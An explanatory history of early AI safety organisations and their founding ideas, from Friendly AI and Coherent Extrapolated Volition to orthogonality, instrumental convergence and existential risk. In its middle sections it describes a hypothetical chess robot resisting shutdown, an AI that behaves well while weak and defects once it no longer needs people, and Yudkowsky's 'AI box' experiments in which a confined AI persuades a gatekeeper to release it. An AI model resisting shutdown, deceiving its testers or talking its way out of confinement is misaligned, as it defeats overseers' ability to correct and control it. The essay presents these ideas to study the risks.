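# Early AI safety organisations: how MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI, CFI, CHAI and OpenAI began, what each set out to do, and how they differ

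## Seven organisations and the terms they share

Between 2000 and 2016 a small number of philosophers, programmers, scientists and donors in Britain and the United States founded seven organisations wholly or partly because they worried about very capable artificial intelligence (AI). The first was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Five more followed between 2012 and 2016: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Their founders shared a few ideas about what intelligent machines might be like, but disagreed about whether to work on the mathematics, advise governments,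 change how computer scientists design machines, or build the machines themselves.

Some of the dates are uncertain by a year. MIRI dates its change of name to 2013, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates it to 2012. CSER's founders announced their plan in 2012, but the *Timeline of AI safety* dates the centre's launch to 2013. CFI won its funding in 2015 and opened in 2016.

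| Organisation | Founded | Place | Founders | Host or legal type at the start | First stated purpose | Position in late 2026, or last dated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute / MIRI | 2000 | Atlanta area; San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Independent US nonprofit | Create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI | Active; campaigns for a halt to AI development |
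| FHI | 2005 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Study technologies that could transform human existence | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge, UK | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | Study threats to human survival, above all from technology | Joined Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023 |
| FLI | 2014 | Boston area | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Independent US nonprofit | Support work that safeguards life and steers new technology well | Organised a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025 |
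| OpenAI | 2015 | San Francisco | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Independent US nonprofit | Advance AI for the benefit of humanity, without a need for financial return | AI developer; its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 |
| CFI | 2015–16 | Cambridge, UK | Huw Price, Stephen Cave and others | University of Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Study the opportunities and challenges of AI, near and far | Joined the same Cambridge institute in 2023 |
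| CHAI | 2016 | Berkeley | Stuart Russell and others | University of California, Berkeley | Turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems | Still a Berkeley centre in 2025 |

MIRI stated its first purpose in its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its founders used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay that way. FHI had a much wider remit, with AI as one of several subjects. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, says its mission was to study "humanity's big-picture questions", and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* describes its goal similarly.

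### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine that could prove theorems and draft contracts, but not nurse a patient or mend a roof, might meet the first definition but not OpenAI's.

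Superintelligence is a more advanced stage, and Burden et al. quote Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom deliberately didn't specify how it would be built, so the term covers both a computer program and an enhanced human brain.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden et al. count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. This definition doesn't specify whose values the system should follow, which is partly why AI governance is a separate subject. Governance means the rules, institutions and agreements that decide who builds and uses AI, and how. A system that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned even though governance had failed disastrously.

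### The orthogonality thesis

Two claims about intelligent agents recur in the founding arguments. Bostrom (2012) gave both their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". As with the two axes of a graph, a position on one does not determine the position on the other.

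A satellite navigation device is an everyday example. The driver types in a destination and the device searches for a fast route. Whether the driver is going to a hospital or to a bank they plan to rob, a better search finds a better route but doesn't change the destination.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition lets him answer the most natural objection, that a very intelligent being would come to see what is morally right and then act on it. One reply comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. An agent might have moral beliefs that do motivate it, and also a standing desire strong enough to override them. Or it might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truth. Bostrom borrows an example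 from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future suffering except suffering that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly.

Bostrom concedes some exceptions at the margins. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, at FHI, later defended a narrower version of the claim in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and one of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect learner that no real computer could run. He then argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too, which is what matters in practice.

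### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already argued that some of a superintelligence's behaviour could be predicted even though goals can vary so widely. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which he presented at the first conference on AGI in March 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system that seeks a goal has reason to improve itself. In doing so, it will tend to make its goals precise, as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are), and then to protect that function from change. It will also tend to protect itself and to acquire resources.

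Omohundro's best-known case is a chess robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine that exists to play good chess plays none once it is off, so it should try to stay on. If the robot wins some of its games, stopping someone from reaching the switch raises the number it can expect to win. Nothing in the goal "win at chess" counts against doing so, and the robot has this reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. This reasoning gives rise to the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that neither prevents nor causes its own switching off. Researchers at MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI all later worked on it.

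Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful version. He argued that attaining several instrumental values, things worth having as means, would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His counterexample, which also illustrates the thesis, is that most people file a tax return without any urge to do so. They want very different things from life, but trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all of those things.

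Bostrom discusses five such means and qualifies them. An agent whose goal reaches into the future usually has reason to survive so that it can keep working towards that goal. For the same reason, it should keep its present goals, although it might change them so that others can trust it in a bargain. Greater intelligence generally helps too, but not always. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. The last two means are better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to gather resources. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using more resources to check that it had really made 32. It would stop only if checking had some drawback that mattered to it, or if it had something better to do.

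### What the theses leave open

Neither thesis is a forecast. Orthogonality concerns which agents are possible, and these may include agents that nobody would ever build. Bostrom warns in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who know how to build one. He also thinks a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing the goal down. It is less obviously right for language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of human writing. Researchers will need experiments to find out what goals, if any, such training produces.

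The instrumental convergence thesis is also weaker than summaries can make it sound. It describes what is "likely" for "many" agents and does not allow anyone to predict particular actions. Bostrom admits that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. Burden et al. also question the assumption that a superintelligence would consistently maximise some measure of expected value. People do not obviously behave like that, so human-level intelligence does not require it, and Burden et al. are unsure whether higher intelligence would.

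The two theses imply a danger to humanity only if we also assume that somebody will build a very powerful agent and that its goals will conflict with human interests. If both assumptions hold, Bostrom's argument is strong. It also raises a problem for testing, because a machine might cooperate with people when cooperation is the best way to achieve its goals at the time. Its makers could then learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

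### Where the worry came from

The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument behind much of this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

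Good's first steps are hard to fault, but the explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows without limit. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Good's argument does not establish which pattern would occur.

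In the 1990s transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, discussed the idea on internet mailing lists. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in one of these, the Extropians list. In March 1999 Yudkowsky launched his own list for people who wanted to bring about the "Singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He posted a plan for doing so on 1 January 2000, and the Singularity Institute was founded that July.

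Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders of MIRI, the first of the seven organisations, wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. That assumption is close to a denial of the orthogonality thesis. Bourgon dates the shift of focus to around 2003, after Yudkowsky had decided that he was completely wrong. The change may have been more gradual, since Yudkowsky's 2001 description of the institute's work, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, already included benevolent goals as a research topic.

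Outsiders found all this eccentric, including the astronomer Martin Rees, who would help to found CSER in 2012. His *Our Final Century* (2003) placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writers on the Singularity, at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden et al. recount.

### The people in common

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, co-founded both CSER and FLI. He had already put money into AI safety, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists him and the investor Peter Thiel as the field's key funders before 2013. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, founded CSER with Tallinn and Rees and then became CFI's first academic director. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed research at FHI in Oxford before he became CSER's first executive director, and he later helped set up CFI.

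Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, founded CHAI, advised CSER and FLI, and led Berkeley's part in CFI. Elon Musk funded FLI's first research grants and sat on its advisory board. He then co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman from its launch in December 2015 until he left its board in 2018.

Several of the founders had read the same few authors, and some relied on the same donors, so the seven organisations do not represent seven independent judgements that advanced AI is dangerous. Russell's support carries more weight than another mailing-list recruit's would have, because he had made his name in the field whose direction he was criticising.

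DeepMind could be counted as an eighth organisation. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, Tallinn was an early investor, and when Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Histories of these organisations usually treat DeepMind separately because it was a company from the start and because its founders, though concerned about safety, said its purpose was to build general intelligence.

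Like DeepMind, OpenAI set out to build AGI, but as a nonprofit with a declared duty to humanity. Even after it added a partnership for investors, its Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, according to its *Form 990* for 2020. DeepMind's investors had accepted no such condition. The two companies differ in legal form and declared purpose, but the difference is much harder to see in their daily work, since both train very large models and compete for the same customers.

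## Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute set out to build a general AI ten years before DeepMind and fifteen before OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's purpose from its early tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

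The founders had in mind what they called a seed AI. Yudkowsky explained in 2001 that this meant an AI designed to understand, modify and keep improving itself. Programmers would write only the first version, which would start the chain of better and better designs that Good had described.

Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* set out a technical plan for the architecture of such a mind. He published a first version in 1998 and rushed out a second in May 2000, in time for a meeting of futurists. In July 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for writing AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003 and never built a seed AI.

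### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that at 16 he made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality. It led him to think that he only had to start a powerful self-improving process and it would turn out well. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was 20. He was born in September 1979, so he admitted it between September 1999 and September 2000, around the time the institute was founded.

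His papers from that year are consistent with this date. In September 2000 he took a break from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a small additional paper on friendliness. By April 2001, that paper was more than twice as long as everything else in the document, according to *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

The *Timeline* places Yudkowsky's wider change of view, including his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, between 2000 and 2003. Some later histories date the institute's turn towards risk to 2005, when it moved to California and gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere. These dates are compatible, because Yudkowsky's opinions could change years before the institute's public work did.

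The institute still wanted to build AI after 2005. Its 2007 mission was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. That year it made Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, its director of research, and in 2008 it supported the launch of his OpenCog project.

### Friendliness, obedience and rules

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans. The definition covers systems that have just reached human level and those far beyond it. Safeguards therefore cannot depend on a machine's limited intelligence or false beliefs, which it may outgrow.

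Yudkowsky argued that designers of a Friendly AI should assume that the machine will improve very quickly, that nobody will be able to read its thoughts, and that its programmers will have made basic philosophical mistakes. He compared this to the caution of an engineer planning a toll bridge. While a cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will come, a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

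A perfectly obedient machine could fail this definition. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everybody. The AI has done what it was told, but anyone who hears the story knows that the person did not want this. Yudkowsky hoped to give the machine the same understanding, so that it would act well even when a programmer had described the right action wrongly.

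Yudkowsky also did not think that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would work. In his 2004 essay, he imagined human values as a sum of 245 parts, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x). Ten commandments might give a machine rough copies of ten of these parts. The machine would then disregard the other 235, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He admitted that real human motives are not so tidy, but this makes the list of rules even harder to write.

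He therefore divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular decision right, and acquisition is the ability to learn what is right. Structure is whatever makes the AI seek to learn it and treat its programmers' corrections as help. Yudkowsky thought only the problem of structure was unique to Friendly AI. If programmers solved it, their mistakes about content would be small risks, because the machine would help fix them. CHAI later built its research on a related idea.

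### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Even a machine designed to learn would need some account of what it was trying to learn. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay offered one, beginning with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew more.

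Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agreed. He called the result Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) and meant it as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

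A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement here does not mean a majority vote. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people's distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. The AI should not start filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut itself down.

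Some conflicts of value would disappear under this procedure. Yudkowsky had earlier imagined a planet whose political parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so the facts about accidents would settle the dispute. But if two peoples claimed the same valley, and each still wanted all of it after learning everything relevant, their wishes would cancel out and the AI would not intervene. That would favour whichever people already held the valley.

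Yudkowsky considered a worse case in which 80 per cent of humanity remained selfish even after extrapolation and voted to deprive the other 20 per cent of any say. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design. He thought doing so would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and that if he drafted ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

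To defend this restraint, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would advise them not to write their own morality into it, and he concluded that he should follow the same advice. He left open the possibility of a safeguard called the "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it.

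This is a good argument against programmers who are too sure of their own morality, but it does not make CEV neutral. Somebody still has to choose how to extrapolate a mind and how much opposition should block an action. Yudkowsky conceded this when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He proposed starting with the humans alive today and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees should count. A member of the threatened 20 per cent could reasonably prefer a flawed bill of rights to having none.

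Yudkowsky declared part of the essay obsolete within two days because he had confused a method for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main problems with the proposal, that it would be extremely hard to implement and that human values may not converge. The central idea persisted despite these doubts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) recommended a system that discovers what people would want on reflection, because programming in a particular moral theory would raise many philosophical and ethical difficulties.

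### The case for solving the problem in advance

The institute's founding argument was that an AI might improve itself very quickly, and that greater intelligence would not make it benevolent. There might be no chance to correct the first serious failure, so somebody had to work out how to give an AI good goals before anyone built one.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program to become superintelligent in "weeks or hours", because transistors are much faster than neurons, an AI can add more hardware, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. He recommended planning for this speed as a precaution, but he also thought it was the most likely outcome.

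The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in November and December 2008. The institute later published the exchange as a book, which opens with a thought experiment about companies that make tools. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and such links can form loops. Hanson asked whether anyone should invest in a company that claimed to have found a loop strong enough to leave the rest of the economy behind.

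Hanson thought such a company was very unlikely to succeed, since economies grow through many innovations that firms share, sell and copy. He thought AI might make growth much faster, but expected much of the economy to speed up together. Yudkowsky replied that a machine that improves its own thinking also gets better at making further improvements, while ordinary tools do not redesign the minds that use them.

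They disagreed about how much progress comes from a few deep insights that one project could keep to itself. So far events have fitted Hanson's view better, since several companies have built systems of similar ability within months of one another. But people did most of the research behind those systems, so this is only weak evidence about what will happen when machines do the research.

Even sceptics have more readily accepted the claim that intelligence does not bring benevolence. Caplan (2016), an economist who answered Yudkowsky's argument point by point, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a subtler doubt in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He observed that programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how helpful it was. If developers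 treat helpfulness as part of intelligence, a successful AGI may turn out friendly without any special theory. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would eventually seem irrelevant or meaningless.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains a possible answer. An AI trained to make humans smile might please everyone while it was weak, and later cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Karnofsky was right that developers work on ability and helpfulness together, but Bostrom's worry about testing also applies here.

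Yudkowsky thought programmers had to "Get it right the first time", because a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology would be too powerful to stop. He also did not trust confinement. In three "AI box" experiments, two in 2002 and one in 2005, he played a confined AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he succeeded each time. He did not publish the conversations, so the experiments show only that some people can talk others into doing this. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to misbehave.

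One can also doubt that a hostile superintelligence would destroy us. Karnofsky pointed out that humans are enormously more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. If mosquitoes could negotiate, we might prefer a deal. The comparison is only a little comforting, because humans still kill mosquitoes in large numbers. A more serious weakness is that the claim that a failure would be final depends heavily on the claim that AI would advance quickly. If AI takes years to pass human level, people may be able to survive its early failures and learn from them.

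Karnofsky's best objection was to the plan to solve the problem in advance. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched on its AI, even if it had a proof that the AI was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and suitably experienced people had checked the proof. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, who had commented that cryptography experts with decades of practice still find that a proof of security is wrong or relies on the wrong definition of security.

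Yudkowsky agreed that programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he wanted a structure that could recover from them. But programmers would have to get that structure right without fully testing it, so Karnofsky's objection applies to it too. The work may still have been useful, because if machines improve in weeks, there will be little time for experiments, and an imperfect theory may be better than none.

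### Karnofsky on tools and on the organisation

Karnofsky suggested that people should avoid building agents. In his terms, tools and agents both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool only shows the user A and its likely effects. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores many routes and displays the best one, but does not try to make the driver take it.

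He argued that nearly all existing software works as a tool or could do so, and that an AGI might too, in which case it could even help researchers design a safe agent. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on Friendly agents and ignoring tools.

Yudkowsky replied briefly in the comments on Karnofsky's post, accepting that tools might be somewhat safer but arguing that the mathematics of a powerful planner would be nearly as hard to get right whatever people called it. Other readers raised practical worries. One noted that the most valuable plans from an AGI would be long and complicated, so people might follow them without understanding their purpose. A system administrator said he usually wrote a program to answer a question and then, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible.

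The administrator's comment now looks the most perceptive. Companies first offered language models as chatbots that answered questions, and later let them operate browsers and write and run code. Karnofsky had considered that people might choose agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either, and that the world would need security measures to stop them.

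Karnofsky was just as critical of the institute as an organisation. It had published little for its size and had few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

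Luke Muehlhauser had become executive director in November 2011, seven months after he arrived as an intern. He told Karnofsky that the complaints about past competence were generally correct, and in the comments he described reforms such as having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". Muehlhauser still maintained in a longer reply that the institute deserved donors' money. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later led, became one of the institute's largest funders.

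### From the Singularity Summit to MIRI

Much of the institute's public reputation came from the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012. The first was at Stanford, and later ones moved between the San Francisco area and New York. The speakers included enthusiasts for faster technological progress, such as Ray Kurzweil. They were an odd choice for the main event of an institute that expected the first superintelligence to be disastrous unless someone had already solved a very hard problem.

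In 2012 the institute gave up much of this outreach. It turned its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In December, Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had acquired the Summit. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

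By then it had begun its programme of mathematical research with its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. When Karnofsky discussed strategy with the staff in October 2013, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible (Open Philanthropy, 2013). But the institute had not entirely abandoned its first purpose. Its 2013 mission statement still included a plan to build a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals", if that proved necessary.

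## Existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge: FHI and CSER

The Singularity Institute asked how to make AI benevolent. Nick Bostrom asked more broadly what kinds of disaster could permanently ruin humanity's future, and he called the danger of such a disaster an existential risk. FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge both made existential risk a central subject, and studied AI alongside pandemics and other threats.

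### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk while he was at Yale, three years before FHI opened. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. It contrasted losses that people can recover from with final ones at three scales: a stolen car and a fatal crash for one person, a recession and a genocide for a whole country or people, and the thinning of the ozone layer and an existential risk for the whole species. The bad outcome of an existential risk would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

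The second half of that definition is unusual. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, explained the definition by listing four ways humanity could fail. It could die out early. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. It could reach maturity and waste it, for instance if unconscious machines replaced people and left a rich world with nobody to enjoy it. Or it could start well and ruin everything later. "Humanity" here includes whatever our descendants become, so he would not count the end of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe if our species had changed into something better.

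A global catastrophic risk has a much lower threshold. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review of the book (Baum, 2009). Other writers use different thresholds, and the term has no single precise definition, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a Cambridge review.

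If a pandemic killed 90 per cent of the world's eight billion people, the death toll would be 720 times the threshold for a global catastrophe. It would not be an existential catastrophe, however, if the 800 million survivors still had libraries and machines and their descendants rebuilt within a few centuries. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", but added that this did not make them acceptable. The same pandemic would be existential if humanity never rebuilt, and nobody alive at the time could be sure whether it would. Bostrom thought permanent collapse was possible because we may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, although surviving records would help people rebuild.

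A world tyranny can be an existential disaster even if it kills no one. Bostrom's 2002 list includes a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to make itself safe from revolt. Whether a tyranny counts as existential depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable. By the same reasoning, a tyranny that fell after 500 years would be endurable too, although some twenty generations would have lived under it. He was comparing disasters with the whole of the future, and on that scale 500 years is short.

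Bostrom argued in both papers that most existential risk comes from human activity. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for hundreds of thousands of years. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. But only survivors can do this calculation, and their species would have a record of survival however dangerous their planet was. FHI researchers studied this bias for years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, reports that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall took it into account and still found a strong case that human-made risk is higher.

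Humanity has no long record of surviving new technology. In 2002 Nick Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

### Astronomical Waste

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years.

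Bostrom had quantified a similar idea in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which Sandberg calls a foundational paper for FHI's later research. He assumed that human lives are usually worth living, that two good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived. He then estimated how many lives our local supercluster of galaxies, which contains about 10¹³ stars, could support. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, they could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10³⁸ possible lives. Even without simulated minds, if each star could support ten billion ordinary humans, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

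Despite the cost of delay, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to create as much good as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions today might speed up or delay the settlement of space by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, and raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains 1 per cent of it. Bostrom therefore calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that many writers now use the term to mean the loss of the whole future, although Bostrom's title referred to the cost of delay.

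The argument supports a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and restated in 2013: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. In the worst case we will all die soon whatever we do, so following that rule would mean enjoying the time we have left.

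### Objections to the argument

Many people will object to the first step because they care much more about making existing people happy than about creating more happy people. In 2003 Bostrom considered a version of this view, in which only present people matter. Extinction would then be bad because it cuts their lives short, by perhaps 40 years each on average. He thought this would make existential risk very important but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. The case for the work is still strong on this view, since six billion people were alive at the time and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have been worth as much as saving 60 million of them.

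The same view can justify faster technological progress. If there is even a small chance that new technology will let people now alive live for thousands of years, they have a reason to want it before they die of old age. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares only about present people would have to weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of killing everybody. Such a person could reasonably take risks with AI that Bostrom's own argument rules out.

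Another difficulty is discounting, the usual practice in economics of giving future benefits less weight than present ones. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, 10³⁸ lives ten thousand years from now count for less than one life today, and the argument fails. Bostrom wrote that some discounting would leave his conclusion intact, but this seems true only if the rate is very low or falls over time. The better reply is that the reasons for discounting money don't apply to suffering. Invested money grows, and a richer person needs an extra pound less. It is much harder to see why a child's pain should matter less because the child is born later. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would be as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

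A better reason to discount the future is that it may never arrive. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century, for ever. It can then expect to survive about nine more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century adds only one. The astronomical numbers therefore depend on the danger being temporary. Bostrom gave three reasons to think it is. Once people live on many planets, a disaster on one can't kill everybody. A mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and it would have superintelligent advisers to help it foresee trouble. These reasons are plausible, but the third assumes that somebody has already worked out how to make a superintelligence trustworthy.

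The size of the numbers is itself a reason for suspicion. Bostrom's most conservative estimate in 2013 was 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, so reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Including simulated minds raised his estimate to 10⁵². He wrote that even if this figure had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by 10⁻¹⁸ of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. It is reasonable to distrust a method when an error that large makes no difference to its conclusion. Nobody could measure so small a change in risk, or even know whether a given project had raised or lowered it.

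Bostrom's main case doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. In 2013 he described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question, though he admitted they relied heavily on subjective judgement. If they are even roughly right, we can justify working on existential risk the same way we justify paying for a fire brigade.

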